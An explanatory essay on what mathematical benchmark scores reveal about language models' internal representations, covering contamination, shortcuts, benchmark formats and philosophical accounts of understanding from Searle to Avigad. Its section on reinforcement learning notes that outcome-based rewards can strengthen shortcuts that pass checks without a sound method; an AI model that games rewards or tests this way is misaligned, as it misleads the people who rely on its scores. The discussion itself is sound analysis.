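# What mathematical benchmark scores show about a language model's internal representations

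## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Researchers compare language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by testing them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. The best models now score close to the maximum on many mathematical benchmarks, and in 2026 models also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far test scores can settle whether a model contains anything that stands for the numbers, shapes and relations in the problems it solves.

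A school problem reproduced in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), shows the difficulty. Two sisters plant the same number of flowers each. Twenty more flowers grow and ten die. The sisters then put four flowers in each of five baskets. How many did each sister plant? The baskets hold 5 × 4 = 20 flowers. If the sisters planted x flowers in total, x + 20 − 10 = 20, so x = 10 and each planted 5.

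A model that prints "5" may have recalled the answer because the problem, or a close copy, was in its training data, which researchers call contamination. It may instead have used a shortcut, a method that gives right answers on the test items without using the relation the test's designers want to examine. At least two shortcuts work on this problem. A model could copy the number of baskets, which is also five, or it could subtract the deaths from the growth and halve the result, (20 − 10) ÷ 2 = 5, without using the number of baskets. Or the model may have some internal stand-in for the unknown number of flowers and for what happens to it, and compute the answer from that.

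Recall, a shortcut and a representation of the problem can all produce the right answer, and they then earn the same mark. Their answers differ only when the problem changes. With six baskets the right answer is 7, but the recalled answer and the subtract-and-halve rule still give 5, and copying gives 6. Sound working can also be marked wrong. In the solution that Amjad and colleagues print under the problem, every step is correct, down to 10 ÷ 2 = 5, but the last line is "Final Answer: 6", so a program that reads only that line gives the solution no marks.

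### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long number usually takes up several. In pre-training, developers run a huge body of text through the network and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that fix how it computes, so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token actually comes next. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, write the goal like this:

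$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{t} \log \pi_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, D for the training text, x_t for the token at position t in a passage x, and x_{<t} for everything before it. π_θ is the probability the model gives to the token. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about −0.69 to the sum; at 0.99 it adds about −0.01. The formula doesn't refer to mathematics. A high probability for "42" after "17 + 25 =" raises the sum because "42" usually follows, and any internal arrangement that produces this probability raises it by the same amount.

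A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) describes today's language models as having developed a system for representing what words mean, although nobody builds a dictionary into them. It quotes a 2018 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on a system with "lots of linguistic knowledge, but it wasn't put in by people". It is harder to tell from outside whether models also develop mathematical knowledge this way, because correct answers look the same whatever process produced them.

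The network first converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them and can mix in information from earlier tokens. The network's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. It computes new activations for every text, but its parameters stay fixed once training ends. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. The mechanism is the sequence of internal computations that turns a given input into its output.

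Because of this loop, a model can write down intermediate steps and then read them back. Wang and colleagues report that even the simple instruction "Let's think step by step" has improved accuracy. The written steps, known as a chain of thought, are part of the model's output, not a transcript of its activations. As the flower solution showed, good steps can still end in a wrong answer.

After pre-training, developers usually train the model to imitate worked answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Wang and colleagues separate outcome-based rewards, which depend on the final result, from process-based rewards, which depend on the steps. Outcome-based rewards suit mathematics because a program can quickly check a number. But, like the final-answer test, they don't distinguish a sound method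 from a shortcut that works on the training problems, so training strengthens whatever computation led to the right number.

### What counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation between input and output a representation. In that sense every network has representations, which makes the question trivial. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman proposes a stricter notion, closer to the one in cognitive science. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if R carries information about z, S can exploit that information, exploiting it enables S to behave robustly towards z, and R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour. These four conditions are jointly sufficient, but Yetman leaves open whether all four are necessary.

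Let z be "this number is even", and let R be some pattern of activations that appears after a model has read a number.

**Information.** Yetman uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

H is entropy, the average surprise at learning a variable's value. If half the numbers in a test are even, H(z) is one bit. A state with one value for even numbers and another for odd ones leaves no uncertainty about parity, so it carries the whole bit. A state that matches the parity nine times in ten carries about 0.53 bits. The condition only requires I to be greater than zero, so it is very easy to meet.

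**Exploitability** requires that the rest of the network be able to condition its behaviour on R in a way that fits what R is about. In Yetman's example, someone who can navigate by a street map exploits its information, but someone who can only soak up spilled milk with it does not. To test this for parity, a researcher might switch R from its "even" value to its "odd" value while the model processes 48, and see whether the model then outputs that 48 is odd. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention.

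Behaviour is **robust** if it survives small changes in the surrounding conditions. A model that correctly classifies "48" but goes wrong on "forty-eight", or on whether 48 apples can be shared equally between two children, does not respond robustly to evenness. Robust behaviour can still be wrong. A traveller who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost repeatedly because they are following the map. A network could likewise track parity perfectly and report it backwards. Yetman differs here from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who ties correct representation to successful behaviour.

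**Mechanistic role** requires that R be among the causes of the behaviour. Without this condition, almost every state would count as a representation, since almost every state correlates with something. For example, any state that carries information about whether a number is even also carries some about whether it is prime, because two is the only even prime. If the model does not use that state when it answers questions about primes, we have no reason to say that the state represents primality.

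According to Yetman, how robust a representation must be depends on the task one wants to explain. Suppose the state actually tracks whether the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. For whole numbers in decimal notation this is not a defect, because the rule never fails. It does fail in base three, where the digits 11 stand for four, which is even. So a last-digit state may fully explain a model's success on decimal numbers and still be a poor candidate for a general representation of evenness.

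The main alternative to representation that Yetman considers is a look-up table, a stored list of inputs and their outputs, which is pure recall. A big enough table can reproduce any finite set of answers, but it cannot go beyond its entries. A table of products up to 12 × 12, for example, has no answer for 13 × 12. Yetman cites an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with a quarter of the game tree left out. When tested on games from the full tree, the model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which a look-up table would be very unlikely to do. But Yetman does not treat such behaviour as proof of a representation either. Similarly, a driver who reaches an unfamiliar school may have used a map, but may also have tried every street or happened to get there through a habit of turning right.

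Yetman's four conditions help separate three questions that people often treat as one. Researchers can measure a model's activations to find out whether it carries the information that a number is even, but they need interventions to find out whether it uses that information. Whether the model understands evenness depends partly on what one takes understanding to be, for instance a set of abilities or a grasp of how facts connect, and the question might remain open even if the model met all four conditions. Yetman stays neutral on understanding and on whether a model's representations concern the world or only features of text.

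### Kinds of benchmark, and the scores in late 2026

Mathematical benchmarks differ in what the model has to hand in, and this affects how much room they leave for recall and shortcuts.

In a final-answer benchmark, the model submits a number or an expression, and a program checks it. The flower problem is an easy item of this kind. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is one of the hardest such tests, with problems that typically take a specialist several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model may reason at length and run Python programs, using up to a million tokens, before it submits code that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. The model is also told to explain its reasoning, but the explanation earns no points.

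In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares recent forecasts of AI progress with what happened. Todd reports that AI's FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 had been 32%. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, which together made up 42% of the set. A model that answered correctly would have lost the point where the stored answer was wrong, so unless the 2025 score is based on the corrected problems, some of the rise may be due to the corrections. The corrections can't easily explain a score as high as 94%, though.

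Epoch AI has published only twelve of the 338 problems, so most developers cannot have trained their models to recall answers to the rest. OpenAI is a special case, since it funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset. A model can also write a Python program that searches thousands of cases, and the calculation then takes place outside the network. The model still has to produce the program, but its activations need not contain the calculation.

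In a graded-proof benchmark, the model writes an argument and experts mark it. A very simple item would be to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. In a full answer, the model would write the two numbers as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1 and show that their sum is 2(m + n + 1), a multiple of two. A hundred worked examples would not count as a proof because they would not cover every pair of odd numbers.

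The best-known test of this kind is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth 42 points in total. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 points in July 2026. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 a year earlier. Huawei announced a perfect score in the same week as RedNote, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report; only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. Companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam. RedNote said that the organisers graded its model's solutions and that the rules forbade human help.

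Research problems are harder to find, because someone must already know a solution before answers can be graded. First Proof (2026), a non-profit project run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten problems with known solutions of at most twelve pages. Thirty expert reviewers graded the results in October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems. ProofCouncil, a harness (software that breaks a problem into steps, checks the work and calls a model many times), solved nine. ProofCouncil runs on GPT-6 Astra, so the two extra solutions came from the software and computing power around the same network. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone. Ten problems are a small sample, but the results show that a score can change without any change in the model, which makes it harder to infer the model's internal states from its score. The reviewers also found adequate citations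 in only four of Astra's ten solutions, which makes it harder to tell what the model took from earlier work.

The third format is the formal proof, written in a language that a program can check step by step. Lean is a widely used language and checker of this sort. In Lean, the statement about odd numbers and a proof of it look like this:

```
example (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b) := by
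  obtain ⟨m, rfl⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, rfl⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n + 1, by ring⟩
```

The first line is the test item, the theorem that if whole numbers a and b are both odd, their sum is even. The model has to supply the proof, which Lean accepts or rejects.

Formal benchmarks can include unsolved problems because the checker can verify a proof without a reference answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and gave each of five models $300 worth of computing per problem to prove or disprove them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. This score is far below the 94% on FrontierMath mostly because of the problems, which were all unsolved and which Bloom picked for their interest and difficulty.

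### From failure to success

Until recently, the debate drew mainly on models' mistakes. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls how people mocked leading models that could not multiply numbers reliably. A model that fails at long multiplication may still hold the right information and lose it in a later step. Its failure is therefore not enough to show, as critics could argue, that it has no representation of multiplication, only fragments of remembered sums.

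Such failures still occur, but they no longer dominate the evidence. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class, the most famous in mathematics. According to Binder, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026.

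So success now needs interpreting, and it is ambiguous in the same way as the "5" in the flower problem, on a larger scale. Nobody writes a perfect Olympiad paper by copying numbers from the question, and a proof of an open conjecture cannot have been memorized. But a model might still assemble a new proof largely from remembered techniques and patterns of argument, work from internal states that stand for the objects in the proof, or do some of each. The finished proof can read the same in every case.

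## What it is to understand mathematics, and what test success shows on each account

If understanding a theorem were just being able to prove it, it would not matter which of these processes produced a model's proof. Some philosophers hold views close to this. Others hold that no score, however high, could show that a computer understands anything. On intermediate accounts, a high score is evidence of understanding but can mislead, because it can have other causes.

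### Symbols without meaning

The best-known argument against computer understanding is the Chinese room. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, directed it against a Yale program that answered questions about short stories. If a man in the story stormed out of a restaurant without paying for a burnt hamburger, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story did not say so. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

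Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside hand him some background information about restaurants, a story and a list of questions, all in Chinese, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. He does not know what the texts are, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it does not understand the story either. Cleverer rules would not change this, since a person could follow any rules about the shapes of symbols without learning what the symbols mean. The same goes for arithmetic, and Searle writes that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing".

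A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese, even if the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and if he does not understand Chinese, no part of him does, including the system. That inference is unreliable, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a man's heart may weigh 300 grams, although the man weighs far more. Searle's better answer is that the part of the man that handles English connects the word "hamburger" with hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese has only the information that one squiggle follows another. Searle also argues that adding a camera and motors would not help, because the camera's signals would reach the man as more squiggles.

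Searle accepts that behaviour can be evidence of understanding. If a robot behaved just like a person and we knew nothing else about it, he thinks it would be rational, even irresistible, to credit it with a mind. But we would withdraw that judgement on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. On his account, then, a perfect score is evidence of understanding only while we don't know what produced it, and we do know that a program produces a language model's score. Looking inside the network wouldn't help, because whatever researchers found there would be one more part of the program.

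The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a 2010 restatement in which Searle says that running a program is not enough for consciousness or for intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. On this version of the argument, Searle could accept that a model has much of what researchers look for in networks, including internal states that meet Yetman's conditions, and still deny that it understands anything.

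In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues against the view that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone. He first puts the view in its strongest form, which defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, including those a judge might have made but didn't. He then describes a machine that fits this definition. Its builders list every possible conversation of, say, an hour, and keep those in which the machine's side is sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine looks for a stored conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. Its replies would always be sensible, but it would only be playing back lines its builders chose.

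Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it, though that processing doesn't have to resemble ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, and thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because we found that their minds worked by quite different methods.

A mathematical version of Block's machine is easy to specify but impossible to build, since a table for adding any two numbers of up to twenty digits would need 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ entries. The thought experiment shows that a system could have a perfect record without understanding, but it does little to weaken the record as evidence of understanding, because real networks have limited memory. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that models memorize some passages word for word,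 but can memorize only a limited amount and demonstrably produce text that was not in their training data.

A lookup table is the extreme case. Millière and Buckner also describe a more careful sceptic, who holds that models interpolate, succeeding on problems similar enough to their training examples and becoming unreliable on others. Millière and Buckner therefore treat success on a task as defeasible evidence of competence, which later findings can overturn.

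### Whether numbers need grounding

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a point similar to Searle's remark about hamburgers. They argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because text does not contain the link between language and the world. Millière and Buckner relate this to the "grounding problem", which Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, for example, since every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

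The worry that a text-only learner is missing something is serious for a word like "hamburger", but it is harder to say what the learner would be missing for "prime number". Children learn to count with things they can see, such as flowers, but nobody has seen the number seventeen, and nobody learned about primes with hundreds of digits by coming across them.

According to structuralists in the philosophy of mathematics, there is nothing more to a number than its place among the other numbers. Paul Benacerraf gave the classic argument in a 1965 paper, "What Numbers Could Not Be". Mathematicians can build the numbers out of sets in more than one way. John von Neumann made each number the set of all smaller numbers. Ernst Zermelo made each number the set whose only member is the number before it:

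$$\text{von Neumann:}\quad 0=\varnothing,\; 1=\{0\},\; 2=\{0,1\},\; 3=\{0,1,2\}$$

$$\text{Zermelo:}\quad 0=\varnothing,\; 1=\{0\},\; 2=\{1\},\; 3=\{2\}$$

Von Neumann's and Zermelo's definitions of numbers as sets both give 1 + 2 = 3 and every other truth of arithmetic. But 1 is a member of 3 only on von Neumann's definition, and nothing in arithmetic can settle which definition is right. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets, or objects of any other kind, and that arithmetic is about a pattern of relations that many different things could fit.

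If so, a text full of sums, definitions and proofs sets out the relations that make numbers what they are, rather than only referring to numbers the way a menu refers to food.

Some philosophers hold a similar view of meaning in general, called inferential-role or conceptual-role semantics, on which the content of a word depends on the inferences people make with it. To grasp "even" is to be able to infer from "n is even" that n + 1 is odd, that n² is even, and that one can pair off n things with none left over. Millière and Buckner report that Piantadosi and Hill use this view to answer the sceptics, arguing that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although it is hard to point to what they refer to, and that text is a rich source of evidence about how such concepts are related.

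Millière and Buckner list several weaknesses in this answer. If every inference involving a word contributes to its meaning, learning a new theorem about primes might change the meaning of "prime". Block, whose version of the theory they discuss, was unsure whether a word's role is its content or only helps to determine it. His version also involves perception and action, which language models lack in any straightforward way. It is also unclear whether a network that has learned which statements tend to follow from others is making inferences or only imitating someone who does.

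A language model's lack of senses matters least in pure mathematics, so the grounding objection is much weaker there. It is stronger for the flower problem, where the solver has to know that dead flowers don't go into baskets. The doubt about imitation remains in both cases. A textbook also contains the relations between the numbers, and no one thinks a textbook understands algebra. The structuralist reply works only if the model itself uses these relations, rather than just having learned from text that contains them.

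On the inferential-role view, understanding "even" consists in making inferences with it, such as inferring that 49 is odd because 48 is even. When a model correctly makes this inference on a test, the inference is part of its understanding as well as evidence of it. But a benchmark covers only a small sample of these inferences, mostly of similar kinds. It may include a thousand questions about whether a number is even and none about whether 48 children can form pairs.

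### Understanding as a set of abilities

Mathematicians often check every line of a proof and still feel they haven't understood it. In *Mathematical Understanding*, the logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) takes this experience as a clue to what understanding is. He quotes Henri Poincaré, who wrote that almost everyone wants to know both whether the steps are correct and "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another".

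Avigad's own example concerns sums of two squares. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are both of this kind, and so is their product, 65 = 4² + 7². This is true in general, and school algebra proves it:

$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2 + (ad+bc)^2$$

Anyone can prove the identity (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)² by multiplying out both sides, but the formula still seems to come from nowhere. Another proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is a² + b², so a sum of two squares is the norm of a Gaussian integer. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so multiplying two sums of two squares always gives another. The terms ac − bd and ad + bc are the real and imaginary parts of (a + bi)(c + di). A grader would give both proofs full marks, but the second also shows where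 the formula comes from.

Avigad proposes that understanding a piece of mathematics means having the abilities needed to reason about it successfully. Understanding a proof includes being able to justify each step and to find the proof and others like it. The proof with Gaussian integers prepares a reader better for the next problem about products.

The same idea applies to concepts, and Avigad's main example is a group. A group is a collection with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the collection. The rule must be associative, so (a ∘ b) ∘ c always equals a ∘ (b ∘ c). One member, the identity, must leave every member unchanged when combined with it, and each member must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The integers form a group under addition, with 0 as the identity and −5 as the inverse of 5.

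A student can recite this definition without understanding the concept. When we say that someone understands it, according to Avigad, we have a bundle of abilities in mind:

- stating the definition;
- recognizing and inventing examples, and seeing, for instance, that subtraction does not give a group, since (5 − 3) − 1 = 1 but 5 − (3 − 1) = 3;
- telling kinds of group apart, such as the hours on a four-hour clock and the settings of two light switches, which both have four members (flipping the same switches twice always restores the start, but moving the clock on by one hour twice does not);
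- applying theorems, for example the theorem that the size of a smaller group inside a finite group divides the size of the larger one, so that a group of seven can't contain a group of three.

The account doesn't specify exactly which abilities understanding requires. Understanding the concept of a group comes in degrees, even though the definition of a group is exact, and we expect more of an expert than of a student. Avigad counts this vagueness in favour of the account, because ordinary talk about understanding is vague in the same way.

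Avigad sets aside how a brain, a network or a community of mathematicians produces the abilities, which sounds like the view Block attacked. But Avigad also says that the account is closer to those that explain understanding by mental representations than to those that define it by behaviour, with the caveat that one cannot separate representations from the processes that act on them. The two statements are compatible if abilities have parts. In Avigad's example, adding long numbers requires the ability to add single digits and keep track of place value. One can describe this structure without saying whether neurons or silicon chips carry it out. A lookup table lacks this structure, because its entry for 48 + 37 makes no use of 8 + 7, so on this reading it lacks the ability a schoolchild has, even though it gives the right answers.

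Scores matter more directly on this account than on most others. If a teacher says that a student understands complex analysis and someone asks what that means, Avigad expects the teacher to list the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. But testing many abilities takes many tests. Examiners can test people on only a few abilities because people who have those usually have the others too. The philosophers Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, point out that exams for people also assume that the candidates haven't memorized a huge library of worked examples.

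Early language models showed that these assumptions can fail badly. Tanswell and Berg write that these models reliably reproduced the classic proof that √2 is irrational, but often failed to prove the same of √3 or √23. They could explain how to invert a 3 × 3 matrix but made many errors when inverting one. Newer models do much better, as Tanswell and Berg acknowledge, but it is still an open question which abilities go together in any given model. A score on one kind of problem is therefore good evidence of the ability it tests, but uncertain evidence of related abilities. On Avigad's account, if a model passed tests of the whole bundle of abilities, over many variations, there would be little reason left to doubt that it understands the mathematics.

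### Understanding as a grasp of connections

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take up the question that Avigad leaves to others. They start from the view, widely held among philosophers of knowledge, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and then look for what makes those connections inside a network. They describe three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal organization.

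At the tier of conceptual understanding, a model connects many descriptions of one thing through a feature, which Beckmann and Queloz describe as a direction. A layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The further the point lies in a feature's direction, the more strongly the model represents the matching thing or property. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When they set this feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. In mathematics, a similar feature would be a single direction for evenness, active for "48", "forty-eight" and "a multiple of two" alike.

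State-of-the-world understanding connects features, so that activating "Golden Gate Bridge" also activates "in San Francisco". It can involve tracking a situation as it changes, as the small Othello model did with the discs on the board. When researchers altered the model's internal record of a disc, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Principled understanding is the highest level. A model at this level no longer relies on stored facts because it has a circuit, a part of the network with a well-defined function, that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that first memorized sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and later learned a general way to calculate them.

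The middle tier fits mathematics awkwardly because it concerns facts that could have been otherwise, and 7 × 8 must be 56. But a model can store this fact as a link between features, the way it stores the location of a bridge. It can also have a circuit that multiplies. Both give 56, but only the circuit would be a case of principled understanding.

A general procedure isn't always enough for understanding, either. Many language models contain induction heads, pairs of components that complete repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text and "Michael" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Jordan". Induction heads work just as well on random tokens. Beckmann and Queloz don't count this as principled understanding, because the procedure doesn't connect any facts. On a benchmark, an induction head could earn marks by copying a number from the question.

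A pocket calculator is a counterexample to consider for this account. It has a compact circuit that produces every sum within its range, yet most people would agree with Searle that it understands nothing. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that principled understanding requires a model to discover the algorithm as well as use it, and that the calculator's engineers discovered its algorithm. This reply excludes the calculator, but it makes understanding depend on a system's history as well as its present organization. Avigad's account excludes the calculator more simply, since a calculator can't recognize an example, explain a step or apply a theorem.

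Beckmann and Queloz discuss another objection, that a network doesn't necessarily understand an Othello board just because researchers can decode the board from its activations. A climate model has no variable for jet streams, but an expert could work out from its state where they are, and nobody would say that the climate model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the Othello model stores the board in a simple form, that the layout of this record seems to mirror the real board, and that changing the record changes the moves. The last point is the most convincing, since it shows that the model uses the record. The evidence about layout is weaker, and Beckmann and Queloz say that nobody has yet shown how the model uses the layout.

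On this account, a score can't show which tier produced it, because higher and lower mechanisms exist side by side in the same network. The Othello model, for example, seemed to rely less on its record of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were enough by then. So it is better to ask what produced a given answer than whether the model as a whole understands. High scores are still indirect evidence of understanding, and they are better evidence when the problems are unlike anything the model could have stored.

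### Whether a model follows the same rule

Even a long run of right answers leaves a gap, and Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein is the usual source for it. Suppose that Ana has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she is wrong, because by "plus" she has always meant quus, which Kripke defines as follows:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

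On this rule the answer is 5. Every sum Ana has done so far, from 2 + 2 = 4 to 31 + 20 = 51, fits quus as well as it fits plus. She may reply that she had a method in mind, such as combining two heaps and counting the result. But she has only counted heaps up to some size, and the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. Kripke asks what fact about Ana makes it true that she meant plus.

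Like Ana's past, a benchmark whose numbers are all below 57 can't distinguish plus from quus, because a model that computes either one scores 100%. Including larger numbers in the benchmark only raises the point at which a function like quus could start to differ from plus.

Tanswell and Berg turn this into an argument about proofs written by language models. They suppose that models have become as reliable as anyone could wish. Even such a model has learned from finitely many examples, so its use of a symbol may differ from ours in some case nobody has checked. It might, for instance, treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it gives 5. They don't claim that models follow deviant rules, or any rules. A random number generator could happen to print 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, which fits "add 2", but the next number could be anything. They conclude that a model's record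 can make us almost certain of its results, but only as a probabilistic test makes us almost certain that a number is prime, and they don't count this as mathematical justification.

One objection is that people also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows that deviations among people are rare and easy to correct. Models, they argue, are more like an alien intelligence and already behave in strange and arbitrary ways.

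This reply makes the argument more believable, but it also makes it depend on evidence. If experience is part of why we trust people, then enough experience could become a reason to trust models. Most of the strange behaviour that Tanswell and Berg cite comes from tests of GPT-4 and earlier models, before models earned perfect Olympiad scores. People still share a biology that models lack, though it is hard to say how much this difference should matter once the agreement is extensive.

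Looking inside a network would help with at least the everyday version of this worry. A network that computes quus needs something that detects numbers of 57 and above, and researchers could look for it. If they found instead that the network handles 68 + 57 with the same circuit as 12 + 13, they would have a reason beyond past scores to expect the answer 125. This wouldn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who can reinterpret the description of a circuit as easily as the word "plus".

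Mathematicians can also read a model's proof instead of trusting its track record. Tanswell and Berg accept this in principle but doubt that it works for complex proofs. They argue that experienced readers know where human authors tend to make mistakes, whereas a model's error can be anywhere, even in routine phrases that no competent author would get wrong, and the confident style makes it harder to spot. They add that people become less watchful as errors become rarer. If they are right, graded-proof benchmarks have a weakness that final-answer tests lack, because the marks depend on graders noticing errors.

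### Symbols as tools

Many doubts about neural networks rest on the belief that real mathematical thinking consists of applying exact rules to symbols. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued for this view in 1988 on the grounds that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". They concluded that the mind works with structured symbols, so a neural network either fails to explain systematic thought or merely implements a symbol system.

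Lampinen (2026), in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, rejects the idea that people are born symbol manipulators. On this view, people are good at seeing patterns and bad at formal logic, so they write symbols down to break a hard inference into steps that are each easy to see. With practice they learn to do some of this in their heads, but never perfectly. Lampinen argues that language models are in the same position when they write out equations or run a program, and that intelligence lies in knowing what to do with these symbolic tools.

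Some of Lampinen's evidence is about people. Adults taught something new may agree with the systematic generalization only 70–90% of the time. In one of Lampinen's own studies, people worked through examples of cyclic groups, which include clock arithmetic, and then did little better than chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also publish mistakes. A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that these are lapses in performance by people who still have an exact competence. The cyclic group study is harder to explain this way, because those people seem not to have learned the rules at all.

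The rest of the evidence comes from the Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard working in Lean, a formal language into which people had translated the problems. A year later a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached the gold-medal standard. Lampinen takes this to show that removing the strict symbolic framework helped. The comparison can't separate the effect of that change from a year of other improvements, but the second result shows that a model can do well at the Olympiad without working in a formal language.

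If Lampinen is right, an occasional slip in a long calculation doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding, any more than it would for a mathematician. A score the model earned using Python would also be a fair measure of its skill, even though part of the calculation took place outside the network, since we don't mark people down for using paper either.

### The evidence that counts on each account

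| Account | What a high score is | What else would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese room (Searle) | Irrelevant, once we know that a program earned it | Causal powers equal to those of a brain |
| Lookup machine (Block) | Evidence, but never understanding itself | The kind of processing behind the answers |
| Grounding (Bender and Koller) | Irrelevant for a model trained only on text | A link between words and the world |
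| Inferential role | A small sample of understanding | Correct inferences of many kinds, and internal states that drive them |
| Abilities (Avigad) | Part of understanding | Success across the whole bundle of abilities |
| Connections (Beckmann and Queloz) | Indirect evidence | Features and circuits that interventions show to be in use |
| Rule-following (Tanswell and Berg) | Evidence of agreement so far | A shared way of life and long experience of agreement |
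| Symbols as tools (Lampinen) | Evidence of skill, with or without tools | Good intuitions about which steps to try |

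## Benchmark scores as measurements of something inside the model

On most of these accounts, a score is evidence of something else, such as abilities the test left out or features and circuits inside the network. Psychologists have long had the same problem, since nobody can observe a child's grasp of fractions directly. To deal with it, they developed the distinction between performance and competence, and the theory of construct validity, which concerns whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. AI researchers have begun to borrow both.

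### Wrong answers from a sound method

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky popularized the distinction between competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of their language, and performance, which is what they actually say. Fluent speakers lose track of long sentences and misspeak when they are tired, but they still know their language. Similarly, a student who writes 7 × 8 = 54 at the end of a three-hour exam may know that the answer is 56. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, a paper on how mental capacities are connected, gives a more extreme example in which someone cannot read a page because their view is blocked, but has not lost the ability to read.

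*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines. Learning systems come close to human accuracy in many domains but fail in ways no person would. Firestone asks when such failures reveal a deep difference in capacity and when they are superficial. According to a summary of this work in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, researchers often give people and machines the same task in different ways, which complicates the comparison. The same summary cites Hu and Frank, who showed that the side demands of a task can hide what a model can do.

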